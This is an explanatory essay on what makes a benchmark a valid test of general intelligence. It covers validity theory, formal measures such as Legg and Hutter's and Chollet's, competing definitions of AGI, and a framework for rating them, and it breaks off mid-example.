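# What makes a benchmark a valid test of general intelligence

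## What validity means for a test of general intelligence

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Most benchmarks cover one kind of work, such as fixing bugs in code or labelling photographs. But the makers of a few benchmarks, or the companies that quote the results, present them as tests of general intelligence, which loosely means the ability to do well on many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Whether a high score on such a benchmark is evidence of general intelligence is a question of validity, a concept psychologists developed in the twentieth century for tests of people.

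### How a benchmark produces a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is "exact match", which means a program marks an answer correct only if it matches the stored one. The model's score is the share of problems it gets right.

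A model is tested inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, its memory and how it acts during the test. The harness can change the score considerably. The model tested in the GSM8K paper had a calculator, for instance, and Bean and colleagues recommend building that aid into the benchmark so that scores don't differ just because testers use different setups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, depending on the harness.

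In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a score from what people conclude from it. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The measurement is 75%. Saying that the system is proficient at competition algebra is an interpretation of that measurement, and saying that it has human-level mathematical reasoning is a claim that goes well beyond the 20 problems. Salaudeen and colleagues call accuracy on textbook linear algebra a criterion, which is something a tester can observe directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, a property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. General intelligence is also a construct, and an unusually broad one.

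### Why validity belongs to an interpretation

Most specialists in testing reject the idea that validity is a fixed feature of a benchmark. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) locates validity in the meaning of the scores, because a score depends on who answers and in what setting as well as on the questions. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) had already described validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can strengthen or undo. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) likewise holds that testers should check the proposed interpretation and use of a score. In Kane's approach, the tester sets out the interpretation as an argument, with steps leading from the performance to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each step.

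The same score can support one claim and fail to support another. Olympiad problems often draw on advanced techniques, including linear algebra, so success on them is reasonable evidence that a system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologists who introduced construct validity in 1955, wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted by Salaudeen and colleagues). *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, describes a website that ranks people's puzzle times and tells them they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. The times may be accurate, but they are not enough to show that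 someone is smarter.

Denny Borsboom and two co-authors, however, argued in 2004 that validity is a property of the test itself. They consider a test valid exactly when it measures what its makers say it measures, which requires that differences in the construct cause differences in the score. Salaudeen and colleagues depart from this view because it leaves out how people use scores to make decisions. That objection is fair when a regulator or a hospital will act on the result. But for the narrower question of whether a machine is generally intelligent, Borsboom's condition is close to what a sceptic wants to know, which is whether the system would have scored lower if it had been less intelligent. Under either view, we have to say what general intelligence is before we can judge whether a test of it is valid.

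### The kinds of validity

The evidence for an interpretation comes in several kinds, and Salaudeen and colleagues adapt the psychologists' list to AI.

**Content validity** depends on whether the tasks cover all the material that matters to the claim. GPQA consists of 448 very hard, expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its coverage is respectable for the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. The coverage is thin for a claim about reasoning in general, because GPQA draws on only three sciences and the multiple-choice format leaves little room for some forms of reasoning, such as abstract problem-solving.

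**Criterion validity** is how well a benchmark's scores agree with a result that people already trust, or predict a later one. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has good criterion validity because models that excel on it tend to excel on other image benchmarks and in practical work such as classifying wildlife. A researcher can therefore use ImageNet accuracy to choose a model for a new image task without knowing what, if anything, the model understands about pictures.

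**Construct validity** is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Testers look for convergence, where the score rises and falls with other measures of the same construct, and for discrimination, where the score does not simply track something else. The pattern of results within the test should also fit the theory, so that items thought to draw on the same ability group together. GPQA shows how hard discrimination is to establish. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question got only 34% right, against 65% for experts. This suggests the answers are hard to look up, but a language model may have been trained on related material. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how much GPQA accuracy reflects reasoning and how much it reflects subject knowledge and memorisation.

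**External validity** means that a result holds in other settings. Studies cast doubt on the external validity of MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, when they found that models' scores changed if the answer options were reordered, which should make no difference to anyone who knows the answer.

Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a score. It matters in practice because the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, but it is less relevant to whether a machine is intelligent.

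Researchers disagree about how these kinds of validity relate. Messick treated them all as parts of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate, reasoning that a test that reliably predicts a useful outcome can be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what it measures. The second position seems more practical for most commercial uses of a benchmark. But a claim about general intelligence is a claim about a construct, so it needs construct validity on either view.

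Messick also named the two main ways in which construct validity fails. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or something irrelevant to the construct can make the test harder or easier. For example, a musician who already knows the piece can do well in a sight-reading exam without being good at sight-reading. The equivalent in AI is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data. Contamination allows memorisation, in which the system recalls a stored answer instead of working one out. Stray clues in the wording or layout of a question also allow shortcuts, which are rules that earn marks without using the ability the test is supposed to measure.

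Researchers who test human intelligence have what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to observable scores. In the Wechsler scales, a family of intelligence tests for people, one such map links an arithmetic test to working memory and a matrix-puzzle test to fluid reasoning, with general intelligence above both. Researchers have spent decades revising such maps against data from people. No comparable map exists for machines, as Salaudeen and colleagues stress, and the human one may not apply to them. A person who does well on matrix puzzles probably has other abilities that usually go with them, but researchers cannot assume the same of a language model.

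### Earlier tests that machines passed

Several tests of machine intelligence looked decisive until a machine passed them. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By 1966 ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by simple pattern matching, could keep up a seemingly intelligent conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with five-minute conversations, and interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Few researchers concluded that this settled the question of machine intelligence. A system can succeed in a short conversation by imitating a human manner convincingly, even if it has few other abilities.

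Similarly, many people regarded strong chess play as a mark of intelligence for decades. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, but it could do nothing else. It lacked transfer, the use of something learned on one task or in one domain to do better on a different one.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that US lawyers take to qualify. On GPQA, however, a system based on GPT-4 scored only 39%, compared with the experts' 65% that served as the human baseline. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored experts with PhDs on a subset of GPQA, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

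Psychologists distinguish crystallised ability, the use of knowledge and skills already learned, from fluid ability, the solving of unfamiliar problems. This distinction explains much of OpenAI's caution. An exam for people tests both, and examiners can accept the mixture because no candidate has read more than a small fraction of what is in print. A language model has trained on a vast quantity of text, so the same exam may mostly measure its crystallised ability. Later benchmarks therefore emphasise novelty, which is how far a task differs from what the system encountered before the test and, in the stricter sense, from what its developers encountered too.

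### How benchmark makers handle validity now

Bean and colleagues have made the most systematic study of whether benchmark makers attend to validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out articles that did not test the capabilities of language models, did not introduce a benchmark with results, or required audio or video. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that offered a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

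Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Bean and colleagues class 47.8% of these definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. (The tally in their appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, puts the share slightly above half, so the figure is only precise enough to say "about half".) Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measures the intended phenomenon, and even that figure is generous, because the reviewers counted articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

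The articles did worst on statistics, with only 16.0% using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because a gap between scores can be due to chance. Suppose two models score 75% and 80% on 100 questions. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of ((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 100), or about 5.9 percentage points, which is more than the five-point gap between the models. Comparing the models question by question can reduce that error, but researchers still need to calculate it before claiming that one model is better.

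These percentages are rough. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles had moderate agreement at best, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a check of 50 articles, the automatic screen kept 89% of those that human readers would have kept, so it probably lost some eligible benchmarks. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and these often feature in claims about general intelligence. The overall picture is still poor, because the gaps are too wide for coding errors to explain, and they appear in articles that had passed review at the field's most selective conferences.

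### Questions for anyone judging such a benchmark

1. What do the makers mean by general intelligence? Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains for the built-in knowledge and experience it uses.
2. Are the tasks new to the system, and did its developers also meet them for the first time?
3. Could the system have memorised the answers?
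4. Could it have reached right answers by a shortcut?
5. Do the tasks span enough domains, and does success in one carry over to another?
6. Did people and machines work under comparable conditions, including the harness, and which people supplied the human baseline?
7. Does the score agree with other measures of the same construct, and with performance outside the test?
8. What does a high score then entitle anyone to conclude, particularly once the benchmark reaches saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them?

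## Deciding which definition of intelligence to test

A test of general intelligence has to start from a definition, but "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has never had one agreed meaning. The term spread in the 2000s after the computer scientist Shane Legg suggested it as a book title, according to Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart's *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). Under a definition Legg published with Marcus Hutter, a tester would measure how much reward a system earns across every environment a computer could simulate. Under Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", the tester would compare the system with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, and under OpenAI's Charter, with people at work. Chollet's definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, requires tasks the system has not prepared for. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency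 of a well-educated adult, which requires a set of tests adapted from human psychology.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others, so the choice of definition partly decides the result.

### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by experts and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then put the idea into mathematics. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and a numerical reward. The agent does not know the rules in advance and has to learn from the rewards, much as a laboratory animal does. Its "universal intelligence" is:

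Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The environments may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
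- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so simple environments count the most.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. The razor is a principle for choosing which explanation to believe, and using it to decide how much each environment should count towards a score requires a further assumption.

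To see how the formula works, suppose only two environments exist, both simplified from ones Legg and Hutter describe. In Switch, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In Slide, it can rest for a tiny reward or climb a playground slide, which earns nothing until it slides down and gets a larger reward. Suppose the shortest program for Switch is 3 bits long and the shortest for Slide is 5 bits (real ones would be much longer). The environments' weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A remembers its last move but never plans ahead, so its expected reward is 0.9 in Switch and 0.2 in Slide. Agent B plans ahead but has a poor memory, so its expected reward is 0.4 in Switch and 0.9 in Slide.

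- Agent A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119
- Agent B: 0.4/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.078

Agent A has the higher universal intelligence because it does better in the simpler environment, even though B earns more total reward (1.3 against 1.1).

The formula gives sensible answers in some familiar cases. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight and the machine earns little anywhere else, so Legg and Hutter place it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. They wonder whether a person's universal intelligence is high compared with some learning algorithms', because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. If people did score badly, many readers would conclude that the formula measures something other than general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

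The definition also ignores how an agent chooses its actions. An agent that looked up every move in a gigantic table would get full credit. Legg and Hutter say they do not care, because such an agent would still solve a huge range of problems. People who think intelligence requires working things out will reject this, and no calculation can settle the disagreement.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

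The obstacle is K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, because no program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one with K above a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. Trying out every short program does not get around this, because some programs never stop, and no general method can tell those apart from slow ones.

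Testers can still approximate K, and Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, which nobody can fully check. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather keep a strong definition and admit that every test of it is imperfect. The point also holds for benchmarks, since developers can tune a system to any fixed set of tasks. But it does little to help a tester judge how far an imperfect test falls short.

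### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the machine that runs the program. It may be 5 bits on one machine and 3 on another. Mathematicians have proved that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string, and for many purposes that difference is harmless. But Legg and Hutter's formula has K in the exponent, so a difference of 2 bits changes a weight by a factor of 4.

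Suppose a second reference machine swaps the lengths in the example, with 5 bits for Switch and 3 for Slide. Agent A now scores 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 = 0.053 and agent B scores 0.4/32 + 0.9/8 = 0.125, so the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's Legg–Hutter score can depend on the weights given to environments. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on whichever reference machine it uses for its own calculations. They construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and a reward of 1 forever if it is any other. They then choose new weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least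 0.999. By a related construction, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are very contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make only a minor difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and the later result does not refute that. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. A tester could reasonably trust the formula to separate a random agent from a very capable one. It would be harder to trust its ranking of two capable agents with different strengths, because a difference of two bits was enough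 to reverse the order above.

### Attempts at a practical version

Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. They also proposed replacing K with measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the complexity computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness built a test that approximates the universal intelligence measure.

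José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in the C-Test, a set of letter sequences similar to those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12, because it alternates between a forward series and a backward one. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only looks at a sequence and never has to act.

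Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out a more ambitious "anytime" test, intended for any biological or artificial system, present or future. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), a project that implemented part of the idea, explains that an anytime test should quickly find the test-taker's level and give a better estimate the longer it runs. The test has to adapt because a fixed set of questions for apes, people and machines would be far too easy for some and impossible for others. The trials in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compared AI algorithms with people.

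A practical test of this kind still needs an actual programming language for its environments and a limit on its length. Whoever picks them is choosing a reference machine, so the earlier problem remains.

### No free lunch

Such choices also matter because all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 and called it a "no free lunch" theorem.

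Suppose, for example, that a system sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111), and the opposite rule is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule scores 50% and no rule is more intelligent than another. Now suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up 40% of the time and the other six share the remaining 20%. "Repeat the last digit" is then right about 87% of the time and the opposite rule about 13%, only because some sequences are more common than others.

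Some critics concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. That is correct, but it means that the measure depends heavily on the weights. Hibbard adapted the measure to simpler, finite machines in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011) and proved a no-free-lunch result for it. He concluded that the measure is unbiased only with some constraint on the reference machine. In an earlier version of the paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), he took this as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

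The idea of general intelligence is compatible with the theorem if the distribution of tasks comes from the real world, which is full of stable objects and patterns that repeat. Nobody needs a system that copes equally well with every logically possible world. Chollet similarly limits his measure to tasks within human experience. But this restriction doesn't determine how to weight the tasks. A nurse, a farmer and a mathematician face different problems, and a tester could weight those problems by how often they occur, how many people face them or how much depends on the answer. There are facts about all three, but someone still has to decide which of them should set the weights.

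### Levels of performance and breadth

Most of the industry discusses AGI in terms closer to ordinary work and skills. *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, separates performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do to a given standard. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel give the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", where Morris and colleagues placed the general systems of about 2024. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, performs at the Virtuoso level, but only in a narrow domain.

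To apply these levels, a tester needs a broad list of tasks, results from skilled adults on each, and a rule for what counts as "most". The choice of rule can greatly change a system's level. For example, a system might reach the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and the 20th on the other four. It would be a Virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means at least eight out of ten. Current AI systems often have uneven abilities like these.

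Researchers also disagree about which tasks to include. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which puzzles Blili-Hamelin and colleagues because physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test made up of one physical task, in which a machine enters an average American home and makes coffee. A language model could reach a high level on the DeepMind scale without being able to attempt Wozniak's test.

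According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as either narrow or general, and they replace this with five grades based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step. It argues that earlier efforts neither cover the breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people robustly, so it proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities for testers to work from.

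### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar test in 2005. His "employment test" measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that a program can do acceptably. OpenAI's definition is more demanding because the system has to outperform people and be highly autonomous. A question-and-answer benchmark is poor evidence that a system can do people's jobs, since most jobs involve more than answering questions.

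The word "most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by its value in wages or by the number of people who do it. In an economy with 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each and 60 care workers who earn $30,000 each, a machine might outperform every office worker but be unable to do care work. Office work accounts for $3.6 million of the $5.4 million in wages, so the machine would outperform humans at two-thirds of the work by value but only 40% by number of workers.

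Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the economic definition treats unpaid work as less important, which is a value judgement. Morris and colleagues rejected definitions based on economic value alone for a related reason: people value things that the market does not. A company may also replace workers with a machine because it is cheap and quick to copy, even if the way it does the job has little to do with human thinking. The economic definition is sensible for forecasting AI's effects on jobs, but it is weaker as a definition of intelligence because a change in wages could alter the result without any change in the machine.

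### Whether evidence can settle the choice

These disputes suggest a philosophical argument about the whole project of testing for general intelligence. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. "General intelligence" has several established uses, which can give different verdicts on the same system.
2. Choosing among those uses depends partly on purposes and values.
3. A test result shows how a system did under a definition that somebody has already chosen, so no test result can make the choice.
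4. Therefore, test results alone cannot establish that a benchmark is a valid test of general intelligence.

Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several. One, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence. Another requires a system to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult would arguably meet Marcus's definition but clearly fail the other.

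To support the second premise, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Health is another, since calling a person healthy describes their body and also implies that its condition is good. Similarly, calling behaviour intelligent partly praises it, so a definition of intelligence reflects a view about which behaviour deserves praise. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, for instance, an agent that was brilliant at making paperclips and wanted nothing else would count as highly intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest an alternative in which intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, so the paperclip-maker would lack an important part of it.

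The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a similar pattern in 1956. He argued that some terms from politics, art and morality are "essentially contested", which means that competent speakers will go on disagreeing about how to apply them even when nobody is confused. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies the idea to AGI. The term expresses approval, has several parts that people can weigh differently, and is open to revision as new cases appear. People who use it also know that others use it differently. Gallie also required people who disagree about a term to recognise a shared example of it, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Legg and Hutter designed their definition to work without a human standard. Gallie's account is therefore a useful analogy, but AGI has not been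 shown to fit it.

A dispute from 2023 illustrates the third premise. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that existing language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts. Marcus, among others, considers arithmetical and logical reasoning necessary for AGI. Another arithmetic test would not have resolved the dispute, because both sides accepted that the models were bad at arithmetic and disagreed about how much that mattered.

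Testers could avoid settling which definition is right by stating one and showing that the benchmark is valid relative to it, which is close to what Kane's approach to validity requires. Morris and colleagues start out in a similar way, saying that they want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond that these are different goals, and the best standard for one may not be the best for another. A standard for assessing risk, for example, depends on which risks seem most important. They add that a shared standard tends to become entrenched once institutions organise their work around it. Both points are right, but testers can still honestly make a limited claim. They can say that the benchmark is a valid test of skill acquisition on a certain kind of puzzle, but they shouldn't shorten this to "general intelligence" in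 the headline.

The definitions might also converge. Thick concepts don't always produce endless disagreement. Doctors, for example, agree about most cases of good and bad health. A sufficiently capable machine might also pass every test on every definition, in which case the choice of definition would not change the verdict on that machine. This seriously limits the argument, which matters most for systems with uneven abilities. But agreement about one very capable machine would not show that the definitions mean the same thing, and it would not help to rank earlier machines.

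The best reply is that researchers can judge a definition by what its scores predict. IQ scores gained much of their credibility because they predict academic performance and success in other mentally demanding work. If scores under one definition of machine intelligence predicted how systems do on a wide range of new tasks, and scores under the others did not, researchers would have a good reason to prefer that definition. A defender of the argument can ask which outcomes the scores have to predict, since a business and a mathematician may care about different ones. That answer works if each definition's scores predict only the outcome its supporters favour, but it is much less convincing if one definition's scores predict nearly everything that anyone cares about. The third premise is therefore too strong. Researchers can't choose a definition from test results alone, but they can use the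 results to rule out definitions whose scores predict nothing useful, which could in principle leave one clear favourite.

### A framework for judging claims about AGI

If more than one definition survives, people still need a way to handle public claims that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for this, called DAF-AGI. It does not pick a true definition. It rates how well each definition would work if independent judges had to use it to decide whether a particular system is AGI. There are five ratings:

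- **Clear test:** whether competent judges could agree on what counts as passing or failing.
- **Breadth:** whether the definition fixes a wide range of domains in advance, or requires success in conditions the system did not prepare for.
- **Autonomy:** whether it states clearly if a system must set its own goals.
- **Standard:** whether it says exactly whom or what to compare the system with.
- **Stability:** whether the threshold keeps the same meaning over time.

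Aguilera Briones groups the definitions into families and rates a representative of each:

| Family of definitions | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people on a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
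| Human ability profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No single definition | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The first family does badly mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and leave "human" vague. The economic definition gets "partial" throughout because it names a comparison with workers but doesn't specify which occupations, what quality of work or how much supervision. Morris and colleagues get only "partial" for a clear test because they describe what future benchmarks should be like but don't supply the tests. The last row covers people who, like Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, doubt that one shared definition is available or desirable.

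Aguilera Briones does not add the ratings into a total. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rules. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own definition and has an interest in the verdict. Under the audit, this doesn't count as proof that the definition is wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to certify the verdict.

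Aguilera Briones considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he finds that only the first family of definitions supports the claim. The levels, the ability profile and the skill-acquisition tests do not, and the economic definition can't settle it without evidence about jobs. These results apply to the systems in those sources, and newer systems could get different ones. Even then, the claim would sound stronger than it is, because it uses a well-educated adult as its standard without requiring the system to match that adult across the full range of abilities.

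The ratings deserve some caution because Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores alone, and he says independent raters have yet to check them. Some ratings are also debatable. Skill acquisition gets "high" for breadth because its tasks are new to the system, yet he reports the criticism that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The human ability profile gets "high" for a clear test because psychologists have a century of experience in building such tests, but he accepts that this does not show that the tests measure the same property in machines. The table omits Legg and Hutter's formula, which would probably rate well for breadth and badly for a clear test, since nobody can calculate the score.

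The ratings also depend on the definition's purpose. Aguilera Briones chose the purpose of reaching public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, because regulations, contracts and investments can depend on them. Someone who wants an early warning of danger might prefer a definition that sometimes raises a false alarm, and a forecaster might prefer one that follows a measurable trend. He expects both to weight the criteria differently.

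## Making the tasks new to the system

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and a test can only measure this if its tasks are new to whoever takes it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued for the definition, expressed it mathematically and introduced the first version of ARC-AGI as an attempt to test it. The two later versions have the same aim, but their designers had to look for other sources of novelty as machines mastered the earlier puzzles.

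### Why skill alone is weak evidence

Skill at chess is good evidence that a person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing how to play. A strong player must have learned the game using a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. Chollet argues that the same inference fails for machines, because their developers can give them skill without that general ability, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying huge amounts of training data.

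He illustrates the second way with a lookup table. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, together with a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar one in the table. With unlimited data, the program will eventually play well, but it will be no better than before at handling anything unlike its examples.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

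Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. He does not object to testing skill when the skill is what someone wants. A company that needs a chess program should test how well the program plays chess.

Some readers accept this argument but not the definition Chollet builds on it. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet says he is offering a definition researchers can use, not the one true definition.

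### Chollet's measure

Chollet's measure divides what a system achieves by what it had to work with:

Intelligence = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], summed over every curriculum C that brings the system up to skill θ

- The scope is the range of tasks under consideration, here those within human experience.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it.
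- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. A system that reaches θ in only some courses of training gets a lower score.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1. Take the shortest program that responds perfectly to the training situations, and the shortest program that reaches θ in the test. GD is the fraction of the second program that someone would still have to write if they already had the first program and the system in its starting state.
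- P stands for priors, also between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of the test solution that the system's starting state already supplies.
- E is experience, the new and relevant information that the system receives during training. If a fast learner masters a task in ten steps and a slow learner needs 100, the slow learner's E covers all 100.

In Chollet's measure, a task has generalisation difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the training data isn't enough to solve the test. His example uses labelled points on a line. In training, a system is given −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true", and one of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The test point is −0.1, and its correct label is "true", so the short rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 but 0.65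 away from −0.75. If the short rule had also worked on the test point, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and the system would get no credit for solving the task.

To see how the fraction works, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 10. Both start with priors of 2, but the first needs 3 units of experience and the second needs 48. (The units are only for illustration, because difficulty and priors are fractions in the real formula.) If the other terms are equal, the scores are:

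- First system: 10 / (2 + 3) = 2
- Second system: 10 / (2 + 48) = 0.2

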